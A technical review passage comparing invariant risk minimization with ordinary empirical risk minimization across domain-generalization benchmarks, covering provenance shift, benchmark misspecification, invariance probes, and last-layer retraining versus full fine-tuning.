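A more recent comparison includes a case where IRM did much better than ERM. In *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on three datasets, with three runs each.

In the CelebA dataset of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. The researchers selected photographs so that smiling correlated with gender, and gave IRM each person's gender as the domain. Average accuracy was 75.2% for IRM and 67.6% for ERM. In the worst domain, IRM scored 72.2% and ERM 47.1%, a difference several times larger than the standard deviations.

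The Adult dataset contains census records, and the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The models trained on Black men and on women who were not Black, and the test covered all four combinations of race and sex. IRM and ERM scored essentially the same in the worst group, at 78.8% and 78.5%.

The third task was to predict the price of houses built after 1950 from data on houses built between 1900 and 1950. The five decades of construction in the training data served as domains. IRM's average squared error was 0.483, worse than ERM's 0.466. IRM's results also varied about twelve times as much between runs as ERM's.

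IRM received domain labels in these experiments and ERM did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the invariance penalty. On CelebA, the information about gender may account for much of the gain. Inferring domains with an algorithm can help a great deal or do harm. ZIN, which infers them from other attributes such as age and hair colour, reached 65.7% in CelebA's worst domain without any gender labels. EIIL, which also infers domains, reached only 49.5% there and nearly doubled ERM's error on house prices.

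Wang, Zhong and colleagues designed a method to correct a weakness in IRM's penalty, which depends on the average error in each domain and so can miss a few difficult examples. In CelebA these would be the people who do not fit the correlation between smiling and gender. A second network learns to give such examples more weight within each domain, and the method uses those weights to compute both the error and the invariance penalty. This raised the worst-domain accuracy on CelebA a little, from IRM's 72.2% to 73.6%. The gain was larger on house prices, where the average error fell to 0.396, below ERM's.

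The same paper shows how unreliable these methods can be when an unstable feature's relationship with the label reverses. In one synthetic dataset, the unstable feature matched the label 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 20% and 0.1% of the time in the test domains. The stable feature matched the label 80% of the time in every domain. V-REx averaged 42.4% accuracy in the test domains and the new method 44.7%, both worse than guessing. The standard deviations were about 22 points, so accuracy must have varied widely between runs. In a separate set of three runs at the same difficulty, the new method scored 68.4% even in the worst group.

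### Text confounded with its source

Like X-rays, text can reveal its source, and a model can then guess the label from the source. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) call a change in the link between source and label "provenance shift". Their example is a hospital that first supplies notes selected for mentioning drug abuse and later supplies ordinary notes. A model that learned to associate that hospital's style with drug abuse will then report drug abuse too often.

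Their toolkit creates such shifts by selecting examples from existing datasets. In training, the label was positive for about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other. The main test reversed these percentages. A model that predicted the label from the source alone would be right 80% of the time in training and 20% in the test. Both sources appear in both sets, so this tests a changed relation between source and label rather than an unfamiliar domain.

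Tan and colleagues ran 18 methods on six datasets. In three of them the confounder is the source of the text:

- SHAC, in which the task is to find drug abuse in clinical notes from two institutions
- MIMIC-Location, in which the task is to predict death in hospital from notes on emergency and other admissions
- HateSpeech, which combines artificially generated text with posts from a white supremacist forum

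The confounder in the others is the patient's sex, whether a comment mentions Black people, or whether a passage is fiction. The researchers used each method to fine-tune BERT, a language model from 2018. Following DomainBed, they tried 16 random settings per method, chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

IRM matched or beat ERM on all six datasets, but by no more than four points. Averaged over the six, worst-group accuracy was about 48% for ERM and 50% for IRM. Downsampling, which discards training examples until source and label are unrelated, gave 64%. It is a fairer comparison for IRM than ERM is, because downsampling and IRM both require the source of each training text.

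The way the researchers chose the settings probably limited IRM's performance. The validation data had the same link between source and label as the training data, so a model that used the link was likely to score well. IRM's full penalty took effect only after a warm-up period, and in four of the six datasets the chosen warm-up was longer than training. On SHAC, for example, the warm-up was 3,211 steps, but training lasted 500. In the other two datasets, the chosen penalty weight was only 1.9, although the search allowed weights up to 100,000. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the effect of a strong penalty, but it shows what developers are likely to get if they tune IRM on data that resemble the training set.

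IRM's condition is also a poor match for this kind of shift. For example, a certain phrase might appear, at every hospital, in 80% of the notes on patients who die and 20% of the notes on those who survive. At a hospital where 80% of patients die, a patient whose note contains the phrase has a 94% chance of dying. At one where 20% die, the chance is 50%. The phrase is equally informative at both hospitals, but IRM's constraint would reject it because the probability of the label given the phrase differs. This problem disappears if the text determines the label with certainty. Tan and colleagues adopt a more suitable condition from Veitch and colleagues, that predictions be independent of the source among texts with the same label. But conditional adversarial training, which aims at this condition, did no better than ERM on average, so a mismatched condition cannot be the only reason for the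 weak results.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. When calculated separately for each source and then averaged over the three source datasets, it was 0.74 for both ERM and IRM and 0.73 for downsampling. When the texts from both sources were ranked together, it was 0.69 for ERM, 0.70 for IRM and 0.76 for downsampling. ERM therefore ranked texts from a single source about as well as the other methods did, and its main fault was to score one source's texts too high relative to the other's.

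The researchers also chose when to stop training ERM by its accuracy on the reversed test data, but that accuracy still did not come close to its accuracy under the original link. A good score under the original link did not predict a good one after the reversal. The size of the shift was a much better predictor, and a linear fit on it explained 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three source datasets. Developers can therefore estimate the drop in accuracy in advance by testing a model on samples with different links between source and label.

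Downsampling requires a record of the confounder, and it discards too much data when the confounder has hundreds of rare values, such as a patient's other illnesses. There is also no obvious way to apply it to a continuous confounder, such as exposure to pollution.

### Invariance penalties for language models

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, applied IRM to a language model that writes out its reasoning, rather than to a classifier, whose labels are usually single words or numbers. They studied distillation, in which a small model learns from the worked answers of a larger one. The small model was LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023, and they trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

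GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of each of 50,000 problems and rewrote it as four problems, one each in mathematics, medicine, law and science, with each subject treated as a domain. After filtering, 39,000 groups of four remained. All four problems in a group require the same reasoning, so anything that helps with only one of them is probably a feature of the subject, not the logic.

The tests used four reasoning benchmarks, each with a shift between training and test data. In one, the training problems came from algebra, number theory and combinatorics, and the test problems from probability, geometry and precalculus. IRM beat ERM on all four benchmarks by 2.4 to 4.0 points, with standard deviations below one point over three runs. V-REx did slightly better than IRM. IRM also reduced the variation between the model's internal representations of the four versions of a problem by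 about a quarter. Each pass through the training data took 3.8 hours with IRM, compared with 2.3 hours with ERM.

Invariance may not explain the gain. IRM was also 1.5 to 2.1 points more accurate than ERM on problems like those in training, where an invariance constraint is normally expected to reduce accuracy. More than half of its average gain on the shifted problems could therefore come from a general improvement in training.

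The other reason comes from an experiment on Cheng and colleagues' own method, which compares the gradients from the four versions of a problem and shrinks the parts on which they disagree. Without the shrinking, the method averages the gradients, which is close to ERM with all four versions in the same batch. This version scored 75.1%, 70.4% and 78.4% on three of the benchmarks, about six points above IRM and eight to ten above the ERM baseline. Cheng and colleagues describe the baseline as using the same data, so it is unclear why it did so much worse. A better ERM baseline might have beaten IRM.

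The full method, which suppresses the disagreeing parts, scored 79.4%, 74.8% and 82.1% on the same benchmarks. Comparing gradients may suit language models better than IRM's penalty does, but the evidence so far comes from one model and one paper.

The experiment also shows how easily this kind of test can give misleading results. Accuracy rose by about ten points when the researchers let different versions of the same problem appear in both the training and test sets. The training data then contained the logic of the test problems, though not their wording.

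### ERM and IRM scores

The table gives scores as percentages, except for the wildlife score, which runs from 0 to 100, and the house price error, where lower is better. Figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

| Study | Test | ERM | IRM | Backbone | How models were chosen | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainBed | Average of seven datasets | 66.6 | 65.4 | Mostly ResNet-50 | Training-domain validation | 2021 |
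| DomainBed | Average of seven datasets | 63.2 | 62.0 | Mostly ResNet-50 | Leave-one-domain-out | 2021 |
| DomainBed | Average of seven datasets | 68.7 | 66.9 | Mostly ResNet-50 | Target labels | 2021 |
| WILDS | New hospital | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 | DenseNet-121 | Separate validation hospital | 2021 |
| WILDS | New wildlife cameras | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 | ResNet-50 | Separate validation cameras | 2021 |
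| WILDS | Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 | DistilBERT | Worst group in validation | 2021 |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | CelebA, worst domain | 47.1 ± 7.3 | 72.2 ± 3.4 | ResNet-18 features | No rule stated | 2026 |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | Adult, worst group | 78.5 ± 0.4 | 78.8 ± 0.7 | Tabular model | No rule stated | 2026 |
| Wang, Zhong and colleagues | House prices, average error | 0.466 ± 0.006 | 0.483 ± 0.074 | Tabular model | No rule stated | 2026 |
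| Tan and colleagues | SHAC, worst group | 83 ± 3 | 85 ± 2 | BERT-base | Worst group in validation | 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | MIMIC-Location, worst group | 37 ± 6 | 40 ± 5 | BERT-base | Worst group in validation | 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | HateSpeech, worst group | 51 ± 5 | 51 ± 3 | BERT-base | Worst group in validation | 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | Hospital deaths by sex, worst group | 28 ± 2 | 31 ± 4 | BERT-base | Worst group in validation | 2026 |
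| Tan and colleagues | Textual entailment by genre, worst group | 36 ± 5 | 40 ± 4 | BERT-base | Worst group in validation | 2026 |
| Tan and colleagues | Toxic comments, worst group | 51 ± 5 | 54 ± 7 | BERT-base | Worst group in validation | 2026 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Graduate-level reasoning (ARB) | 65.1 ± 0.6 | 69.1 ± 0.7 | LLaMA-2-7B | No rule stated | 2026 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Logic questions (LogiQA 2.0) | 61.2 ± 0.7 | 64.3 ± 0.8 | LLaMA-2-7B | No rule stated | 2026 |
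| Cheng and colleagues | Admissions-test logic (ReClor) | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 72.7 ± 0.6 | LLaMA-2-7B | No rule stated | 2026 |
| Cheng and colleagues | New areas of mathematics (MATH) | 58.4 ± 0.6 | 60.8 ± 0.7 | LLaMA-2-7B | No rule stated | 2026 |

Even the studies from 2026 used much older pretrained models, so we cannot tell from these scores whether IRM would help a current one. A stronger starting point does not necessarily make invariance more useful. The ordinary network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on PACS was 3.6 points more accurate than DomainBed's ERM, but aligning the features across all domains still lowered accuracy. The choice of training data may matter more. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small, balanced dataset can make it much more robust than fine-tuning it on a large, unbalanced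 one.

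## Whether the benchmarks can reveal the trade-off

IRM and ERM score about the same on most benchmarks. This may mean that IRM, as it is trained in practice, brings little benefit. It may also mean that the unstable features in those benchmarks remain useful in the test domain, in which case even a perfectly invariant model will score lower than ERM.

### Unstable features that keep, lose or reverse their meaning

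In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Li (2026) derives the condition for a yes-or-no label and two yes-or-no clues. The stable clue has the same correlation $\gamma$ with the label in every domain, while the unstable clue's correlation $\rho$ varies. A clue with a correlation of 0.8 agrees with the label 90% of the time, and one with a correlation of zero agrees 50% of the time. The two clues' errors are independent.

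Li studies logistic regression trained by ERM on unlimited data, with a standard penalty on large weights. If the unstable clue's average correlation in training is higher than $\gamma$, the model follows that clue whenever the two disagree. Compared with following the stable clue, this changes the error in the test domain by

$$\frac{\gamma-\rho_{\text{test}}}{2}$$

In Li's simulations, $\gamma$ is 0.55 and the unstable clue's average correlation in training is 0.80. The formula then gives these accuracies:

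| Unstable clue in the test domain | $\rho_{\text{test}}$ | ERM (unstable clue) | Stable clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.80 | 90% | 77.5% |
| Slightly weaker | 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
| Much weaker | 0.30 | 65% | 77.5% |
| Unrelated to the label | 0 | 50% | 77.5% |
| Reversed | −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

Every row uses the same ERM model. Depending on the test domain, the invariant model is either 12.5 points less accurate than the ERM model or 42.5 points more accurate. As with colour and shape in Coloured MNIST, the invariant model does better only when the unstable clue is less reliable than the stable one.

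Benchmarks resemble different rows. Coloured MNIST reverses the correlation, while *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) removes it at test time, as in the fourth row. Other benchmarks mostly change how the inputs look. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls this a diversity shift, and calls the kind in Coloured MNIST a correlation shift. *NICO++* (2023) presents its low concept shift as a strength, although IRM is meant to handle concept shift.

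The stable clue must also be imperfect. Li proves that if the stable clue always matches the label, ERM gives the unstable clue some weight but never enough to change a classification. Reversing the unstable clue then makes the model less confident but no less accurate. Real networks can fail even when a perfect clue exists, because it may be harder to learn. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) find in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant features can cause models with higher accuracy in the training domains to have lower accuracy elsewhere. They add that more data does not solve this and may make it worse.

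Tests that share a dataset's name can differ greatly in difficulty. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used a version of Coloured MNIST with 2,000 training examples, on which ERM scored 90.0%, IRM 91.0% and a network trained on greyscale images 93.0%. In the original experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, IRM led ERM by about 50 percentage points.

### Accuracy on the line

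Researchers can look for misleading features by comparing many models. They plot each model's accuracy on new data from the training domains (in-domain accuracy) against its accuracy in the test domain (out-of-domain accuracy). On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reviews the earlier studies. In one of them, Miller and colleagues rescaled the accuracies and found that the points lay almost exactly on a line.

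In the example with two clues, the slope depends on how reliable the unstable clue is in the test domain. Suppose that each model follows the unstable clue on some examples and the stable clue on the rest, and that the proportion varies between models. Following the unstable clue on an extra 10% of examples raises in-domain accuracy by 1.25 points. If that clue is 85% reliable in the test domain, out-of-domain accuracy also rises, by 0.75 points. If it is 35% reliable, out-of-domain accuracy falls by 4.25 points, and the line slopes downwards.

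A rising line therefore suggests that whatever helps models in the training domains also helps in the test domain. This evidence is indirect, because models also differ in how well they recognise stable features. A model that recognises them better is more accurate in both the training and test domains, which can hide the harm from unstable features.

Wenzel and colleagues, whose results Teney and colleagues reproduce, found more varied patterns on datasets that also appear in DomainBed. In-domain and out-of-domain accuracy rose together between DomainNet's clip art and its sketches. Models with similar in-domain accuracy had very different out-of-domain accuracy on the shift from PACS's sketches to its photographs. Every model did badly on the shift from DomainNet's infographics to its quick drawings. Wenzel and colleagues found no dataset on which the more accurate models were consistently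 less robust.

### Inverse correlations on real datasets

Teney and colleagues suspected this was because earlier studies had compared too narrow a range of models. They tested the idea on Camelyon17, the tumour-recognition task from WILDS. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random starting points, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ERM. They used ten new random seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models.

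They also trained 24,000 models with a method that produces more varied models. It trains 24 classifiers at once on the same frozen features and penalises them for responding to the same changes in those features. The classifiers all still learn to predict the label, but they rely on different features.

Out-of-domain accuracy usually fell as in-domain accuracy rose among the ERM models built on the same frozen network, but their in-domain accuracies varied so little that the pattern was hard to see. It was obvious among the more varied models, where both accuracies rose together up to a point, after which further gains at the training hospitals came with losses at the new one.

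Teney and colleagues made the pattern disappear by analysing the same results differently. They kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and plotted those from all ten networks together, and the points formed a vertical line. The networks differed so much in overall out-of-domain accuracy that the trend within each network was no longer visible.

They then tried five other datasets, using ordinary training methods and recording accuracy after every pass. They report inverse correlations on four:

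- In classifying research abstracts from a later period, the trade-off was clear both within and between methods.
- In Waterbirds, where the link between a bird and its background reverses by design, it appeared with both frozen and fine-tuned networks.
- In CivilComments, it was pronounced when the whole network was fine-tuned but minimal when only the last layer was trained.
- In yearbook portraits from a later period, the two accuracies mostly rose together, with a small trade-off among the best models.

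On the fifth dataset, hospital readmissions, the correlation was mostly positive. The results for Camelyon17 and the research abstracts are the most informative, because the shift in Waterbirds is artificial and the effect in the yearbook data is small.

When in-domain accuracy conflicts with accuracy in the new domain, researchers who select models by training-domain validation discard the ones that would do best in the new domain. Teney and colleagues criticise a study that reported no correlation between the two accuracies after training every method to 98–99% in-domain accuracy, because in-domain accuracy then hardly varied.

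Teney and colleagues did not test IRM, so their study does not show that it would find the better models. In DomainBed, ERM's average accuracy remained higher than IRM's even when researchers chose models using target labels, so the selection rule cannot fully explain IRM's results there.

### The misspecification argument

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks cannot test what researchers use them to test. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well in the test domain. A benchmark can reveal whether a model relies on unstable features only if the shift makes those features harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this and show that accuracy on the line, a strong positive correlation between models'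 accuracy in the training and test domains, disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that shows this correlation therefore fails the conditions.

A study of datasets from DomainBed and WILDS found that most displayed accuracy on the line. A summary by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), reports that the study also examined CivilComments and found unstable correlations to be a concern there. This fits the WILDS scores, in which IRM made its largest gain over ERM on CivilComments.

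The summary illustrates the danger with a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will do well on test images from treated patients but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. A test set with the same mix of patients as the training set would not expose the problem.

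Averaging over a test set can also hide the trade-off. Suppose an unstable feature helps on half of the test images and misleads on the other half. One model is right on 70% of each half. Another relies more on the feature and is right on 90% of the first half but only 60% of the second, so it averages 75% and looks more robust. A follow-up study by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), uses a method called OODSelect to search existing benchmarks for images where such features mislead. It reports coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which higher in-domain accuracy predicts lower out-of-domain accuracy. Such a search is likely to find a few of these images by chance, so the size and coherence of the subsets are stronger evidence than their existence.

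Averaging over domains has a similar effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested standard methods on Coloured MNIST with each domain in turn as the target. The methods did badly only when the target was the domain with reversed colours. Adding another domain with the usual colours left a large gap between the worst domain and the others. Adding a second reversed domain made the gap much smaller, because the training data then always included at least one reversed domain. The same method can therefore look robust or fragile depending on the benchmark's domains.

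*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) notes that published results on these benchmarks often disagree. It proposes three requirements: ERM should fail on the benchmark, different methods should get clearly different scores, and benchmarks that measure the same problem should agree. It checks eight benchmarks against these requirements, using 22 methods. On ImageNetBG, for example, ERM does not do much worse on any one group of images, and the methods' scores are tightly clustered, so their ranking means little.

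### Measuring invariance directly

Test accuracy does not show whether a model has become invariant. Researchers can measure invariance separately, but different measures correspond to different definitions of it.

The simplest test is a *domain probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict the domain from the model's features. If it does no better than guessing, this kind of classifier can't extract any information about the domain from the features. The probe measures whether the features have the same distribution in every domain, so it would penalise $X_1$ in the three-variable example, even though IRM should keep that feature.

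A *class-conditional* probe is trained to predict the domain from the features of examples with the same label. It can detect a feature whose overall distribution is constant but whose relation to the label changes. Researchers can also measure the statistical distance between the features of each class in different domains. If label frequencies are the same in every domain, this comparison is closer to IRM's condition, but it can still penalise $X_1$.

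Calibration tests IRM's condition more directly than accuracy does, but researchers must check it in each domain separately. In Coloured MNIST, a model that uses only colour and is always 85% confident is perfectly calibrated on the pooled training data, even though it is right 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other.

The table applies the three measures to shape and colour in Coloured MNIST. The last column compares the test domain with the training domain in which colour is 90% reliable.

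| Measure | Shape, any two domains | Colour, the two training domains | Colour, training and test domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a domain probe | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a class-conditional probe | 50% | 55% | 90% |
| Difference in how often the clue is right | 0 points | 10 points | 80 points |

The ordinary probe does not detect the problem with colour at all. The other two do, but the signal is weak in the training domains, which are the only domains a developer without target data can examine.

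### Invariance that stops at the training domains

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, used probes to find out where methods such as IRM go wrong. They split the error in new domains into four parts:

- the error in the training domains
- the extra error that remains in the new domains even if a new classifier is fitted to the model's features there
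- the extra error from requiring one classifier to serve both the training and the new domains
- the extra error from using the classifier that the model actually learned

They measured these parts by fitting new classifiers with labels from the unseen domains, so the method is for diagnosis and not for training.

One dataset was a variant of Coloured MNIST with three digits and five domains. Each digit has its own colour in each domain, and every domain uses new colours. Every method, including ERM, learned features that did not distinguish the training domains, but for all but one method the features still distinguished the unseen domains. Error on the unseen domains was usually above 80%, worse than the 67% or so expected from guessing. Classifiers fitted to the features separately for each domain could still recognise the digits almost perfectly, so the features contained the necessary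 information but arranged it differently in each domain.

The exception was a method that penalises statistical dependence between the features and the domain. At the right penalty weight, it became invariant in the unseen domains too, and its error there fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty destroyed useful features. Invariance in the training domains therefore did not guarantee invariance in new domains, but when it did extend to them, the method was as accurate there as in training.

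On Camelyon17, by contrast, invariance did carry over to the unseen hospital, which the features distinguished about as well or as badly as the training hospitals. But invariance was not correlated with accuracy. In the better models, most of the error came from features that could not separate tumours from healthy tissue at the new hospital, even with a classifier fitted to that hospital's data.

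Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, froze its features and trained only the final classifier. These features distinguished the hospitals well, but error at the test hospital was only 7.7% with ERM and 8.1% with IRM, compared with 28.7% for ERM with a network trained from scratch. The pretrained network and the one trained from scratch differed in architecture and pretraining as well as invariance, and the researchers note that the causal link is unclear. Still, the comparison shows that a model can do well in a new domain with features that reveal the domain.

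Galstyan and colleagues also found almost no correlation on Camelyon17 between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital. Using a separate hospital to choose models, as WILDS does, may therefore help little when the validation and test hospitals differ from the training hospitals in different ways.

### Whether a benchmark should resemble deployment

There is a good case for keeping benchmarks on which ERM does well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to test how useful these methods are in realistic settings. If unstable features usually keep the same relationship to the label in practice, a benchmark in which they do so helps developers choose the right method. Similarly, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry (2020) suggest in *BREEDS* that theoretical work that protects against every sufficiently small change in the data distribution is typically too pessimistic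 to reflect realistic variation.

Selecting benchmarks on which ERM fails also creates a bias. Such benchmarks can show which method handles misleading features best, but not how common such features are, because researchers chose the benchmarks for containing them. A developer who looked only at these benchmarks would overestimate the value of invariance.

The opposing argument is that a benchmark can resemble most deployments and still miss the dangerous ones. Much of the disagreement comes from different goals. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) distinguishes the original formulation of domain generalisation, which most theory follows, from work such as IRM that tries to limit error in the worst unseen domain.

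In the two-clue example, suppose the unstable clue is 85% reliable in most new hospitals but only 35% reliable in a few, while the stable clue is 77.5% reliable in all of them. If 5% of hospitals are bad in this way, ERM has the higher average accuracy, at 82.5%, and a 95% chance of scoring higher on a benchmark with one randomly chosen test hospital. Its average stays higher as long as fewer than 15% of hospitals are bad. But its worst-case accuracy is 35% if even one hospital is bad, and such a hospital would gain little from the higher average.

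Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common such domains are. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency of inverse correlations is hard to estimate, partly because past studies may have systematically overlooked them. Benchmarks that resemble deployment could help measure how often they occur, but they would need to include many test domains and report the results for each one.

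## How fine-tuning on the target domain gains accuracy

Labelled examples from the target domain show how each feature relates to the label there. Fine-tuning uses them to reweight the model's features, change the features themselves, or both. How much data this takes and how badly the tuned model performs in other domains depend largely on which parts of the model the developer allows to change.

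### Reversing one weight

Suppose that a network trained on Coloured MNIST represents shape and colour as separate features. Let $s$ be 1 if the shape suggests label 1 and −1 if it suggests label 0, and let $c$ be the same for colour. The two clues make their errors independently and the labels are about equally common, so the best prediction in any domain has the form

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid s,c)}{P(Y=0 \mid s,c)} = 1.10\,s + w\,c$$

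The weight on shape is the logarithm of the odds that shape agrees with the label, which are 75 to 25 in every domain. The weight on colour, $w$, is the logarithm of the odds that colour agrees with the label. These odds are 85 to 15 in the pooled training data, so $w$ is 1.73 there, but 10 to 90 in the test domain, where $w$ is −2.20.

Most of the benefit comes from changing the weight's sign. If the developer changes the weight from 1.73 to −1.73 and nothing else, accuracy in the test domain rises from 10% to 90%, the highest possible. The log loss falls to 0.29, and adjusting the weight's size as well would only lower it to 0.28.

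A few labels are enough to find the sign of the colour weight. In five labelled images from the test domain, colour disagrees with the label in at least three about 99% of the time. This assumes that the network already extracts colour and that the developer knows which weight to check. Five labelled X-rays would not teach a network to recognise a scanner's mark that it had never learned to detect. The network must also represent shape and colour separately. If its last layer received only a single score combining both, reversing that score would reverse the use of shape as well.

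*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* describes this kind of update for models in general. One part of the model predicts from stable features, another predicts from unstable features, and a formula combines the two predictions. With target labels, the developer refits only the classifier for the unstable features, choosing it to minimise the error of the combined prediction. Freezing the stable part prevents a small, unrepresentative sample from distorting it. Shape is right 75% of the time, so it would be wrong on at least three images in about 10% of samples of five. A developer who re-estimated both weights from such a sample would mistakenly reverse the weight on shape too.

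### Features that ordinary training already learns

Most networks do not neatly separate stable features from unstable ones, but even a network that predicts mainly from an unstable feature may have learned the stable ones. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background.

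One network was trained only on images in which every bird matched its background. On test images that included mismatches, its accuracy was only 38.4% in the worst group, where a group is a combination of bird and background. With the test backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network scored 94% in its worst group, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds but gave more weight to the background.

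Their method, deep feature reweighting, uses this. It trains a network with ERM, then replaces the last layer and leaves the rest unchanged. It fits the new layer to a small dataset, taken from each benchmark's validation data, with equally many examples from every group. In that dataset the background is not correlated with the type of bird, so using it would not improve the new layer's predictions.

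| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Textual entailment (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average accuracies weight each group by its share of the training data, so they estimate accuracy in a domain where the correlation from training still holds. Retraining the last layer lowered these averages by up to five points, so a developer whose target domain resembles the training data would do better to keep the original layer.

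The procedure can therefore remove reliance on confounded information, although it has the same form as fine-tuning on a target domain. How the new layer uses an unstable feature depends entirely on the data it is fitted to, as the table shows for the Coloured MNIST network with separate shape and colour features.

| Data used to fit the last layer | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Accuracy where colour agrees with 10% of labels | Accuracy where colour agrees with 90% of labels |
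|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training domains | 1.10 | 1.73 | 10% | 90% |
| Balanced data, colour unrelated to label | 1.10 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| Test domain | 1.10 | −2.20 | 90% | 10% |

Fitting the layer to balanced data produces the invariant predictor, while fitting it to the test domain produces a predictor that is the best for that domain but very poor for the original domains.

According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Rosenfeld and colleagues trained the last layer of an ERM network on the target domain in 2022 and obtained strong results, which suggests that ERM had already learned good enough features. The experiment motivated a separate method, *domain-adjusted regression* (DARE), which does not include this retraining step. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* nevertheless lists DARE among the methods that need target labels. The retraining results show what can be achieved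 with target labels, and should not count as evidence for DARE in a domain without such labels.

ERM does not always learn the features that a new last layer would need. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on vertically stacked pairs of images. The top image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom image was harder to classify. Both matched the label perfectly in training, and the networks relied so completely on the top image that their worst-group accuracy was 0% when the two images conflicted. A new last layer could still recover the bottom image's class with high accuracy when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the top image matched the label in only 99% of the training examples, a new last layer could recover the class of the cars and trucks too.

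A new last layer can also only reweight the features that the rest of the network computes. An ordinary ImageNet network classified by shape on 21% of images in which shape and texture suggested different classes. Retraining its last layer on images with their natural textures removed raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Developers who need such a large change have to change the features too.

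### Updating the whole network

*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight, so it can learn a feature that the original network lacked, such as a scanner mark that appears only at the target hospital. It also has to fit far more weights than retraining only the last layer would. A ResNet-50, a common image network, has over 20 million weights, but a last layer that distinguishes two classes has only about 4,000.

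*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with training only the last layer (linear probing). It cites earlier experiments by Kornblith and colleagues in which linear probing sometimes did better with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. Those experiments tested the models on new examples from the training domain. Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning often did worse in other domains, which they attributed to *feature distortion*.

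Suppose, for example, that the correct rule is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and that pretraining has produced the ideal feature, $x_1 + x_2$. The model multiplies this feature by a final weight $v$, which starts at zero and should be 2. In the fine-tuning domain, $x_2$ is zero in every example.

Training only the last layer sets $v$ to 2, which gives the correct rule everywhere. Full fine-tuning also adjusts the feature, which becomes $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with both coefficients starting at 1. Gradient descent with small steps raises $v$ and $b_1$ together until their product is 2, and stops at about $v=1.25$ and $b_1=1.60$. The coefficient $b_2$ never moves, because $x_2$ is zero throughout the data and changing $b_2$ would not affect the error. The finished model predicts

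$$2x_1 + 1.25\,x_2$$

The fine-tuned model is perfect in the domain used for fine-tuning and wrong in any domain where $x_2$ varies. There is no confounder, and the correct rule is the same in both domains. The model fails because fine-tuning changed part of a good feature to fit a last layer that was still poorly trained.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Training only the last layer does better in the new domain when the pretrained features are good and that domain varies in ways the fine-tuning data doesn't. Full fine-tuning does better in the domain it was tuned on when the features are imperfect, because it can correct them.

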